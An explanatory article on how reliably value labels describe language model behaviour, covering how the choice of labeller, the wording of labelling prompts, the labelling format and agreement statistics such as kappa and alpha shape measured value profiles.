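# How reliable value labels for AI model behaviour are: the effects of labeller, classifier and prompt wording

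## What value labels are and how they are produced

A value label is a short name, such as "honesty" or "warmth", that a reader attaches to a language model's response to record a value the response expresses. Many of the questions people ask language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no correct answer. *Values in the wild*, a plain-language account of research by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a worker who wants advice about a conflict with their boss. The advice can favour assertiveness or workplace harmony, and either way it expresses a value. Researchers label thousands of such responses and calculate how often each value appears, which gives the model's value profile.

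Developers and researchers use these profiles to compare models, track one model across versions and check the effects of training. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models on examples of fifteen values, one value at a time, then counted labels in the new responses to see whether the intended value had become more frequent. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures how the stances in a model's responses change between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Each of these uses compares two profiles, and a difference between them can come from how the values were measured as well as from the models.

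### What counts as a value

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) defines a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. A consideration is normative if it concerns what is good or what someone ought to do. For example, the thought that an employee owes a manager some warning before leaving is normative, while the fact that the notice period lasts a month is empirical. A response can express a value without naming it, as when a model favours openness by recommending that an employee talk to their manager before resigning.

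The definition covers only what a reader can observe in the text, not what the model is like inside. Arora and colleagues likewise treat values as behavioural traits that show in a model's writing. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic also says that in a later study of its own models it is describing patterns in responses, not attributing values to Claude as an agent.

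Psychologists usually define a value more strictly, as a belief, bound up with emotion, about goals that matter to a person across many situations. By their definition, a person can value honesty and still lie. The behavioural definition doesn't separate holding a value from acting on it, so researchers can count labels without first settling whether a language model has convictions. It also produces some odd results. For example, a model that writes a prayer because a user asked for one has expressed religious devotion under this definition, and Huang and colleagues concede that it is arguable whether the label belongs to the model at all.

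### From a question to a profile

Suppose a user writes: "I've been an accountant for six years and I'm bored. I have four months of savings. Should I quit?" This message is the elicitation prompt, the text that draws a response from the model under study. The model advises the user to find another job before quitting, works out how long the savings would last, and ends by noting that only the user can weigh the boredom against the risk.

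The response then goes to a labeller, who may be a person or another language model, together with a labelling prompt: "Which of these values does the response express: security, autonomy, honesty, achievement?" The labeller picks security and autonomy. After a thousand such exchanges, security has appeared in 620 responses and autonomy in 410, so the profile reads 62% security and 41% autonomy. (The shares can add up to more than 100% because one response may carry several labels.)

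Almost every part of this chain can change while the model stays the same, starting with the wording of the question. If the user had asked "Would it be irresponsible to quit?", the response might well have focused on obligations, which would have made a label such as "duty" more likely.

The same prompt can produce two different pieces of advice, because a language model usually samples each next piece of text at random from a weighted set of candidates. One response may lack the closing remark about the user's own judgement, and so not receive the autonomy label. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of older GPT models by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version gave a different answer when asked again at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of that size between two versions would be weak evidence that the model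 had changed. A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name, so a researcher who believes the model is fixed may be testing two different ones.

Labels also vary with the labeller. A second reader might take the closing remark for politeness and leave autonomy out. Arora and colleagues reused the labelling prompt of Huang's team but gave it to a small open model, Mistral-Instruct, where the original study had used Claude. They chose it for speed and so that others could repeat the work, and they checked its labels against those of people and larger models. Still, the two models may label the same text differently even with the same prompt.

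The same labeller can also produce different labels when given a different instruction. If the prompt limits the labeller to values stated explicitly in the response, it may not label the accountant's case with security, because the response contains calculations about savings but no statement that safety matters. Huang and colleagues used both a broad prompt and a narrow one of this kind.

The last thing to vary is the value list, the set of names from which the labeller may choose. The best-known ready-made list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle in this order: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (personal success), power (status and control), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that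 might upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Values next to each other on the circle have similar motives, and values further apart conflict more. For example, pursuing achievement is compatible with pursuing power but tends to interfere with benevolence. Schwartz summarises the circle with two oppositions, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and reports evidence for the structure from samples in 67 nations.

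Researchers have to decide where to divide the circle, however. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same continuum into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. Arora and colleagues doubt that the original ten suit chat models at all. They think the list presumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and that its categories are hard to interpret and do not fit naturally into a conversation with an assistant. Honesty, which developers care about a great deal, is not a separate value among the ten. In the accountant's case, a labeller using Schwartz's list would probably record security and self-direction, and a profile built from those labels could not show honesty, however candid the advice had been.

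Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, applied the chain at full scale. It drew 309,815 real conversations in equal parts from three Claude models and twenty languages, and a Claude model marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The Decoder identifies the labeller as Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three models under study. Anthropic then compressed the labels into four axes, one running from warmth to rigor, and averaged each model's position on them. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 toward rigor, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between single conversations. Anthropic describes such differences as small relative to that spread. With so many conversations, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, but a small bias in the labeller could.

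### Reliability and validity

The concepts of reliability and validity, from measurement theory, help to sort these problems. Reliability is how consistent repeated measurements of the same thing are, and validity is how well a measurement captures what its makers say it captures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links low reliability to random error, which makes results inconsistent, and low validity to systematic error, or bias, which pushes results in one direction.

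Reliability comes in several forms. A researcher can run the same labeller twice on the same responses, or compare two labellers, usually with a statistic such as kappa that corrects for agreement expected by chance. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds agreement across alternate wordings of the same prompt and agreement among several questions about the same trait. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that repetition is the easiest check with a language model, because researchers can sample it as often as they like, and adds a further form of reliability that matters for models, stability from one version to the next.

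Validity is harder to check because no answer key exists. Chehbouni and colleagues use a framework from Adcock and Collier that divides measurement into four levels. For "honesty", the first level is the everyday concept, which includes telling no lies, volunteering bad news and admitting doubt. The second is the definition a researcher adopts, perhaps "tells the user relevant facts that the user may not want to hear". The third is the labelling prompt, which turns that definition into a procedure, and the fourth is the labels, which are the scores. Validity can fail in moving from any level to the next. Anthropic admitted in its 2025 account that deciding what counts as expressing a value is "inherently fuzzy". That difficulty arises in the early levels, and improving the labeller will not remove it.

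Poor reliability limits validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* repeats an old rule of psychology, "No measure can be more valid than it is reliable". The textbook formula is slightly less strict. It caps the correlation between two measures at the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so labels with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.8 with a perfectly measured target. Labels can also be highly reliable and still have no validity.

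In an invented example, careful readers using an agreed definition find honesty in 30 of 100 responses. A labelling model instead marks "honesty" whenever a response contains the phrase "to be honest".

| | Labelled "honesty" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses honesty | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Does not express honesty | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A second run of the labeller returns the same hundred decisions, so the two runs agree perfectly. Yet only 40 of the decisions are right, and the profile shows 50% honesty where the readers found 30%. If the labeller is then given 100 responses from a second model that is honest just as often but never uses the phrase, that model's profile shows 0%. The 50-point gap between two equally honest models is an example of differential error, which is labelling error whose rate differs between the groups being compared. Collecting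 more responses would not help, because it reduces sampling error but not the labeller's bias. Adding a second labeller with the same bias would not help either, because, as *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) warns, coders can agree consistently on the wrong thing.

A labeller can score texts consistently and still produce scores that barely correlate with people's own ratings. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation whose authors had also rated their own concerns in a survey. A language model scored each text five times for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. The five runs were nearly identical, with a consistency statistic above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the scores' correlations with the authors' own ratings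 were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The model may still have read the texts correctly, since an organisation may stress a risk more in public than in a questionnaire, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina favour an explanation along those lines. Even so, anyone who used the scores as a stand-in for the survey answers would have been wrong, and could not have detected the error from the consistency of the scores.

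Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, had a panel of models name the Schwartz value expressed in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. The reference labels are open to some dispute, because both human annotators agreed with them on only 61% of the texts, though at least one did on 95%. That level of dispute cannot explain such a one-sided error. A value profile based on this model's labels would mostly record concern for everyone as kindness toward friends and family.

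### A changed response and a changed record

The two kinds of prompt have different effects, though both are instructions in ordinary language and are easily confused when a profile depends on "the prompt". If the accountant adds "I have two children", the model may write different advice, with more about the family and less about boredom. The labels change because the behaviour changed, and a user would notice. The model itself is the same, so the new labels show how it responds to circumstances, not that training has altered it.

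If the original advice stays the same and only the labelling prompt changes, from values the response "expresses" to values it "explicitly states", the labeller no longer records security. This is a spurious value shift, a change in the measured profile caused by the measurement.

Storing the responses lets a researcher separate the two cases. If the researcher relabels the stored text with a new prompt or a new labeller, any change in the profile comes from the labelling. To study the question's wording, the researcher keeps the labeller and the labelling prompt fixed, collects new responses to both versions of the question, and checks whether the two batches differ more than two batches from the same version would. Even then, the reworded question may have changed the layout or tone of the response without changing its advice, and a labeller that is sensitive to certain phrases will react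 to that too.

Studies of real conversations cannot hold the prompt constant, because users write it. A model popular with people in distress would look warm just because of who uses it. Anthropic therefore adjusted its comparison statistically for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user had expressed. This adjustment removes differences in what users write only as far as those categories capture them.

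When a researcher asks the model directly whether security or autonomy matters more and records its choice, that answer is both the response and the label. Rewording the question can therefore change both at once, and the researcher has no stored advice to label again.

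## How the labelling task is posed: format, list of values and wording

A researcher can ask the labeller to name whatever values come to mind for a model's response, answer yes or no for each value on a fixed list, rate a single value on a scale, or say which of two responses favours a value more. The table applies each format to the advice the bored accountant received.

| Format | Question | Possible answer | What it can miss | What it can invent |
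|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free naming | Which values does the response express? | prudence, autonomy | a value the labeller didn't think to mention | a generic label that fits almost any response |
| Checklist | Does it express security? Autonomy? Honesty? | yes, yes, no | a value that is not on the list | a few false yeses on every pass through a long list |
| Graded score | How far does it favour security, from 0 to 6? | 5 | a small shift in emphasis | a number for a value the response never touches |
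| Choice | Which of two responses puts more emphasis on security? | the one on the left | a value that both express equally | a preference where the two hardly differ |

### Free naming

Free naming suits a researcher who does not yet know which values to look for. Huang and colleagues used it because they doubted that lists of human values would fit an AI assistant.

The team began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025. To filter out those that left little room for a value judgement, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, place each conversation on one of four levels. The lowest level was for questions with a single verifiable answer, such as the capital of France, and the second was for explanations of established facts. The third was for requests whose answer depends on the person, such as a workout routine, and the highest was for purely personal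 choices, such as whether to become a vegetarian. The team kept the top two levels, a total of 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. Every percentage in the resulting profile is therefore a share of the conversations that the model classified as subjective.

The filter for subjective conversations can let through routine editing requests. Huang and colleagues demonstrated their method on a few public conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. In one of them, the user only wants shorter product titles for plastic chillies and imitation mousse cups. The filter classified this conversation as subjective, and the labeller then assigned it the values helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter filter would leave fewer labels of that kind in a profile.

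A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the values. The researchers told it to look for user values that the AI endorses and helps the user achieve, values the AI promotes through its own choices and framing, considerations it adds that the user had not raised, and values implicit in how it redirects a request. Sonnet then wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and either a list of values, with one to four words for each, or "none" if it found nothing clear. It produced 3,307 different names, and listed an average of 4.0 values per conversation. It listed no values for only 1.4% of conversations.

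The most common label was "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of conversations. Claude may have been helpful in the others too. In free naming, a missing label means only that the labeller did not mention the value, perhaps because four others seemed more worth listing. The instructions can also make a label more likely. Sonnet's first task was to look for help in achieving the user's aims, which is close to a definition of helpfulness, so a prompt without that line might well have produced the label less often. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out such routine service values but kept them because they make up so much of what an assistant expresses.

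One value can also appear under many names. "Technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" are separate entries in the results, and three quarters of all the names occur less than 0.04% of the time. If one name becomes less common, it may only mean that the labeller is using a synonym more often. The privacy software also removes any name that appears in only one or a few conversations, so very rare values never reach the list.

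Huang's team dealt with the synonyms by clustering. Software converted each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and the k-means algorithm grouped neighbouring names. Claude 3.5 Haiku then proposed broader categories and assigned each name to one, and the researchers rewrote unclear category names by hand. Repeating the procedure gave 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical values (31.4% of all labels), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). The researchers had chosen the number five beforehand. A comparison of two models on "practical values" therefore depends on how the names were grouped as well as on the labels themselves.

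### Demonstrated values, stated values and text written on request

Sonnet's main prompt, the broader of Huang's two, covers every value that a response demonstrates. The narrow prompt covers only what the assistant explicitly states about its beliefs, preferences or intentions. In another WildChat conversation, a user wants proof that currency trading breaks Islamic law, and ChatGPT sets out scholars' arguments on both sides and recommends consulting a scholar. The broad prompt produced the labels epistemic humility (admitting the limits of one's knowledge), religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. With the narrow prompt, religious respect and neutrality were no longer listed. For the product titles, the narrow prompt produced "none" instead of the four labels.

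The two prompts produce quite different value profiles from Claude's own conversations. Under the broad prompt, the most common values are service values such as helpfulness and professionalism. Under the narrow prompt, ethical and epistemic values such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty dominate, and they appear more often where Claude resists or reframes what the user wants. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has to state its principles when someone tests them. That is plausible, but the prompts differ in more than explicitness. The narrow one also tells the labeller to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism, so part of the shift from service to ethical values comes from the instructions.

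There is a similar gap for users' values. When Sonnet had to list only the values that users explicitly stated, it found at least one in 45.1% of conversations. The prompt for labelling how Claude responds to users' values also counted values that the user "strongly implies", and with it Sonnet found user values to respond to in 64.3%. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain all 19 points, but the measured share of conversations in which users express values still depends heavily on which prompt a researcher relies on.

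The hardest cases are texts written at a user's request, such as the prayer labelled as showing religious devotion. Huang and colleagues defend such labels by pointing out that a model which refuses content it strongly disagrees with shows some acceptance of whatever it agrees to write. But agreeing to write a text is different from endorsing its message. The people who checked their labels found this distinction harder to make for real-world copy such as advertisements than for fiction, where a reader can attribute a villain's greed to the character rather than to the model.

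For example, the values that most distinguish Claude's marketing copy for the beauty industry include "expertise", "safety first" and "ethical marketing". These may reflect Claude restraining a client who wanted bolder claims or, equally, how cosmetics companies like to describe themselves. A related label, for how strongly Claude supports the user's values, had a clear error of this kind, because the labeller too often recorded "strong support" when Claude was only writing persuasive text on request.

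The narrow prompt tells the labeller not to count text that is only as value-laden as the user's directions require. This is sensible, but it makes the labeller's task harder. For a prayer, for example, the labeller has to judge how devout the text needed to be and count only any devotion beyond that. The broad prompt, which produced the 3,307 names, has no such exclusion.

### A yes/no checklist

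A checklist requires the labeller to answer for every value on the list, so none is left unmentioned. It also prevents synonyms, since "honesty" is always recorded under that name. But the labeller has to make many more judgements, and any of them can be wrong.

Suppose a labeller checks a conversation for each of the 339 values listed in Anthropic's 2026 study and wrongly marks an absent value as present 1% of the time. If four values are present, as the average from free naming suggests, the 335 absent values produce about 3.4 wrong labels per conversation. Even if the labeller finds all four true values, about 46% of its labels are false.

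These errors mostly distort the measured frequency of rare values. At the same error rate, a value present in 20% of conversations would be labelled in 20.8%, which is close enough for most purposes, but one present in 0.1% would be labelled in about 1.1%. Ten out of every eleven labels for the rarer value would be false.

Both inputs are assumptions. The 1% is an illustration, and four may undercount the values present, because a labeller who names values freely tends to stop after the obvious ones. If a typical response expresses fifteen of the 339 values, the share of false labels falls to about 18%. A real labeller's errors would also be uneven, probably more frequent on vague values such as "order" and "engagement", both of which are on Anthropic's list, than on definite ones such as brevity.

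The researcher also has to choose between one prompt that contains the whole list and a separate question for each value. Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, tried both for a competition on detecting values in sentences, using the 19-value version of Schwartz's list and models that are long out of date. The long prompt contained all 19 descriptions, and the model had to return the one value that fitted, or "neutral". The short prompt contained a single description, and the model returned 1 or 0. They measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. Llama 3 70B scored 0.70 with separate questions and 0.26 with the long prompt.

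That comparison favoured the short questions because of its test sentences. Mishra and Morren had aimed for equal numbers of sentences with and without each value, while in ordinary text most values are absent from most sentences. GPT-3.5, answering separate short questions with a few examples in the prompt, scored 0.63 on the balanced sentences but 0.23 on the competition's real test set. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 0.25 on the real test set with the long prompt. Because the models differed, we can't tell which prompt was better on realistic data.

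A score can fall this far simply because the value is rarer. A labeller that finds 80% of the true cases of a value and wrongly says yes to 20% of the rest has an F1 of 0.80 if half the sentences express the value. If only 5% do, the false yeses outnumber the true ones by almost five to one and F1 drops to 0.29, although the labeller's error rates are the same. A researcher who tests a checklist on balanced examples will therefore expect a much higher F1 than the checklist will get on real responses.

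A shorter list of values offers fewer chances for error, but each label has to cover more. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) began with twelve values that arise in questions about climate change and merged them into four. One of these, "social justice", combines fairness to vulnerable communities, care, democratic procedure and liberty, which they describe as individual autonomy and freedom from regulation. They grouped these values because they tend to occur in the same questions. But an argument against a carbon tax on grounds of liberty would then be labelled "social justice", which the person making it would not expect.

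Merging also changes how common a value appears to be. Pan and colleagues gave a question the merged label if it had any of the parts. No part of "social justice" occurs in more than 18.3% of their questions, but the merged value occurs in 27.6%. If a part is wrongly marked as present, the merged value is too, so some of the errors that a long list produces will remain after merging.

### A graded score

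A checklist records "yes" for security whether an adviser mentions it in half a sentence or builds the whole answer around it, while a graded score can show the difference.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, needed a scale of this kind to find requests on which leading models diverge. They drew pairs of values from Huang's list, had language models write user requests in which the two values conflict, and collected responses from twelve models. In one request, written for the pair task adherence and business optimisation, the user wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, telling the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

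The researchers report that asking a model directly for a number often gave unreliable and inconsistent results, so they split the job into two stages. Claude 4 Opus first read the request and its two values and wrote a spectrum of possible answering strategies, from one that extremely opposes a value (0) to one that extremely favours it (6). The labeller then used this spectrum as a rubric and matched each of the twelve responses to the closest strategy. For task adherence in the cloud request, a response scored 6 might provide the paragraph exactly as ordered, one scored 3 might use a more careful figure, and one scored 0 might refuse outright.

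The rubric describes what each score means and is the same for all twelve responses to a request. But each request has its own rubric, so a 4 on one request may not mean the same as a 4 on another. Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing models within a request. For each of the two values, they calculate the standard deviation of the twelve scores. They count the request as a case of high disagreement if the larger standard deviation is at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart.

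The middle of the scale is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues treat 3 as neutral, and a response could score 3 either because it carefully balances a value against its rival or because it ignores the value altogether.

It is also uncertain whether people would give the same scores. The study's main text reports no check of the 0-to-6 scores against human ratings, though it does contain some indirect support for them. Among requests on which OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five broke OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Scores that were pure noise would not predict that difference. However, three language models judged which responses broke the rules. One of them, o3, was also among the five models under test, and the three agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and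 1 is perfect agreement). The scores evidently pick up real differences between responses, but the study does not show whether a 5 for "task adherence" matches what a human reader would call strong adherence.

To find out which values each model favours, Zhang and colleagues returned to free naming, but had Claude 4 Opus name only the values that each of the twelve models expressed distinctively compared with the others. Software then matched these names to Huang's 26 categories. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and OpenAI's for efficiency. This method does not count a value that all twelve models express equally, so a low figure does not mean that a model neglects the value.

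Scores can also be too coarse to show an effect that appears in side-by-side comparisons. Pan and colleagues study steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) so that the text emphasises a chosen value. When a labelling model scored the responses from 0 to 10, the strength of the steering explained less than 3% of the variation in the scores. In side-by-side comparisons on the same data, steered responses won 55 to 65% of the time.

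The 0-to-10 scale did register larger changes. When Pan's team had the model write in a role, such as an advocate for environmental justice, scores for the matching value rose by an average of 2.2 points over 20 questions. A scale like this one is suitable for comparing two models that are expected to differ as much as two roles do, but differences between versions of the same model are likely to be subtler.

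### A choice between two responses

For their main experiment, Pan and colleagues therefore used the labelling model, DeepSeek-Chat, to compare two responses, one from a steered model and one from the same model without steering. They gave it the question, both responses and a one-sentence description of a value, and asked which response placed more emphasis on the value, allowing ties. They repeated each comparison three times, shuffling the order of the responses in case DeepSeek-Chat favoured a position, and used the majority result.

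The researchers tested whether steering raises the chosen value in particular or makes the text more opinionated overall. They took the steered response's win rate on the chosen value and subtracted its average win rate on the other three. This net effect was 5.9 points for ordinary steering and 14.0 for their corrected version, which cancels the overlap between the directions for different values.

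Comparing pairs of responses cannot show how common a value is, however many pairs are compared, because two responses that both neglect the value produce the same tie as two that are both full of it. Research by Tripathi and others, cited by Pan and colleagues, found that side-by-side comparison is also more vulnerable to stylistic distractions than scoring is. Pan and colleagues tested one such distraction, length, and the ranking of their methods stayed the same when they kept only pairs of similar length.

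Most pairs were hard to separate. Almost half of all verdicts were ties, and DeepSeek's three attempts all agreed on only 62% of comparisons.

### Three wordings of one choice

Because so many of the comparisons are close, the wording of the question can change the result. Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek choose between the two responses in each of 50 pairs, using three different wordings. Each pair had one response from ordinary steering and one from the corrected version.

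| Which response… | Pairs won by the corrected version | Share |
|---|---|---|
| places more emphasis on the value? | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| expresses the value more strongly? | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| prioritises the value more than the other? | 33 of 50 | 66% |

A study that used only the "emphasis" wording would report that ordinary steering brings out the values more, while one that used only "prioritises" would report the reverse. The words are not quite synonyms. For example, a response that discusses fairness at length but ranks cost above it emphasises fairness but prioritises cost. The "prioritises" wording also began by stating that one answer prioritises the value more, which discourages a tie.

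The verdicts on single pairs were even less stable than the totals. Any two wordings led to the same choice in only 46 to 60% of the pairs. No pair ended in a tie, so each verdict was one of two options, and random choices at the rates in the table would agree on 47 to 50% of pairs. Pan and colleagues compare this range with the 59.2% agreement they found between two labelling models, but those models chose among three options, and chance agreement was only about a third. On these figures, changing the wording affected the verdicts more than changing the model did.

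To balance the 50 pairs, the researchers chose 20 that had leaned toward the corrected version in the earlier results, 20 that had leaned toward ordinary steering and 10 that had leaned toward neither. The three percentages therefore measure the influence of wording and can't be used to estimate which method is better. The two methods also differ little on the chosen value, winning 56.8% and 55.2% of comparisons against the unsteered model, so many of the pairs were probably close. Wording should matter less where one response clearly favours a value and the other does not.

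Some of the disagreement must also come from DeepSeek giving different answers to the same prompt. Pan and colleagues report no repeat run of a single wording on these pairs, so we can't tell how much. Inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain the whole shift. At most 27 verdicts changed between "emphasis" and "prioritises", and 13 more of them moved toward the corrected version than away from it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur no more than about one time in fifty.

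### Unstable verdicts, stable averages

Changing the labelling model also changed many individual verdicts. GPT-4o judged 7,200 of the comparisons, covering nine steering methods, and agreed with DeepSeek on 59.2% of them (kappa 0.39). Many of the disagreements were outright reversals, in which the two models chose opposite winners. Pan and colleagues tested for this with a version of alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, that treats a tie against a win as a smaller disagreement than a win against a loss. Alpha should have risen if ties were the main source of disagreement, but it fell slightly, from 0.38 to 0.35.

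Yet the main result changed little. On the same 50 questions, the corrected version's net effect was 15.25 points by DeepSeek's verdicts and 15.42 by GPT-4o's. The correction also helped by GPT-5-mini's verdicts, by 7.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts gave a gain of 9.5 points where DeepSeek's gave 8.1. For Llama, the researchers took the most probable answer instead of sampling one.

Averaging explains part of this, because errors that favour neither method cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. The subtraction also helps. If GPT-4o tended to rate steered text as emphasising every value more, that would raise the win rates on the chosen value and the others equally, and the subtraction would remove it from the net effect.

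Smaller differences depended more on the labelling model. One of the nine methods ranked eighth by DeepSeek's verdicts, with a net effect of 1.5 points, but second by GPT-4o's, with 8.1. The large gap at the top of the table is therefore much more reliable than the order in the middle. This comparison also tested a change of labelling model, not a change of wording. Pan and colleagues tried the three wordings only on the 50 balanced pairs and report no net effect for "expresses" or "prioritises", so it is unknown whether the gain of 8 points would hold with those wordings.

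As a further check, human annotators did the same task with the original wording on 240 pairs of steered and unsteered responses, without knowing which was which. Their majority verdict matched DeepSeek's on 70.4% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.51. The three annotators who covered all 240 pairs had a kappa of 0.41 among themselves, so the labelling model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The 0.51 is probably a little too high, because the researchers excluded one annotator whose labels were almost unrelated to those of the other people or of DeepSeek. Basing the exclusion partly on DeepSeek's labels favours agreement with DeepSeek.

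The annotators' choices also support the correction, but for a different reason than DeepSeek's verdicts. In DeepSeek's verdicts, the corrected version does better mainly because it stops raising values other than the chosen one. Its win rate on those values was 42.9%, against 49.4% for ordinary steering, while the two were nearly level on the chosen value. The annotators' choices instead showed an improvement on the chosen value, where they picked the steered response 33% of the time for the corrected version and 15% for ordinary steering. On the other values they picked it slightly more often for the corrected version, 14% against 12%, so their choices did not show the suppression seen in DeepSeek's verdicts. Part of the mismatch may come from the counting, since the human figures do not show how often annotators preferred the unsteered response and how often they called a tie.

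## What agreement figures show and what they hide

Pan and colleagues reported 70.4% agreement between people's verdicts and DeepSeek's, with a kappa of 0.51. The meaning of such figures depends on how common the label is and on what the labellers could see when deciding.

### Percentages, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of responses to which two labellers give the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two people who toss coins to decide whether each response expresses honesty will agree about half the time.

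Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts that credit:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance and negative when it is worse than chance. It suits cases where two labellers each give every response one label from a fixed set, such as yes or no for a single value.

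Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for three or more labellers and calculates chance agreement from the whole group's label frequencies. Every response needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different responses.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) attributes alpha's popularity to its flexibility. It accepts any number of labellers, tolerates missing labels and works for scores as well as categories, because the researcher sets how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a scale from 0 to 6, for example, a 4 against a 5 can count for much less than a 0 against a 6. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa does the same for two labellers. With two labellers and unordered categories, alpha is usually very close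 to Cohen's kappa, and a little lower if the two use the labels at different rates.

For scores, some researchers report a correlation instead, which can hide that one labeller scores consistently higher than another. Suppose two labellers rate four responses for warmth. One gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the scores rise together, even though the labellers never agree on a score. Alpha is only 0.22 if disagreements are weighted by squared distance. The two-point offset does little harm when the same labeller scores both models in a comparison, because it cancels out. But if each labeller scores a different model, two equally warm models will appear to differ by two points.

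An agreement figure also depends on whether it describes one labeller or the average of several. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to grade language models' answers, reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single labeller's grade, below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable. A panel's average grade scored 0.802 on a related measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, because averaging partly cancelled the labellers' individual quirks.

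### The same percentage for a rare and a common label

In the invented example below, two labellers each read 100 responses and mark those that express a given value, once for a rare value and once for a common one.

| | Rare value | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers mark it | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Neither marks it | 90 | 46 |
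| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

For the rare value, each labeller says yes to 6 responses and no to 94. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would say yes with probability 0.06 × 0.06 and both would say no with probability 0.94 × 0.94, so chance agreement is 0.887. Observed agreement is 0.92, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. For the common value, each labeller says yes half the time, so chance agreement is only 0.5 and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.84.

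The low kappa reflects real disagreement about the rare value. Each labeller marked six responses as showing it, but only two of those responses were the same. Nearly all of the 92% agreement comes from responses that neither labeller marked.

Yet both labellers report the value in 6% of responses, so their value profiles are identical. That may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know how common the value is, but the two labellers would give largely different answers about which users or topics bring it out. The totals may also match only by coincidence, with different errors producing the same figure, in which case they might not match for the next model.

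With so few marked responses, kappa is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.65 for the rare value, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the common one. If one labeller had moved two of their six marks to responses that only the other had marked, kappa would have been 0.65. Researchers often describe kappa in the terms of Landis and Koch, who called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". On that scale, moving those two marks would have raised agreement from below "moderate" to "substantial".

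### Why most value labels are rare

Most labels in any long list of specific values will be rare, as they were among Huang's 3,307 names. If a conversation expresses about four of the 339 values on Anthropic's later checklist, the average value appears in only 1.2% of conversations.

Percentage agreement is almost meaningless when labellers mark only a few of many possible values. If two labellers each mark four of the 339 values in a conversation, with none in common, they disagree on eight values. They still agree that the other 331 are absent, so their agreement is 97.6%.

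Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, illustrate the problem with the drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it is not a horse, and adding more irrelevant animals to the list of options raises their agreement further. In a small worked example, three annotators looked for 31 kinds of bias in four news sentences. Average agreement was 91.4%, while a kappa-type coefficient was 0.23. Removing the 20 kinds that no annotator used lowers agreement to 75.8% but does not change the coefficient.

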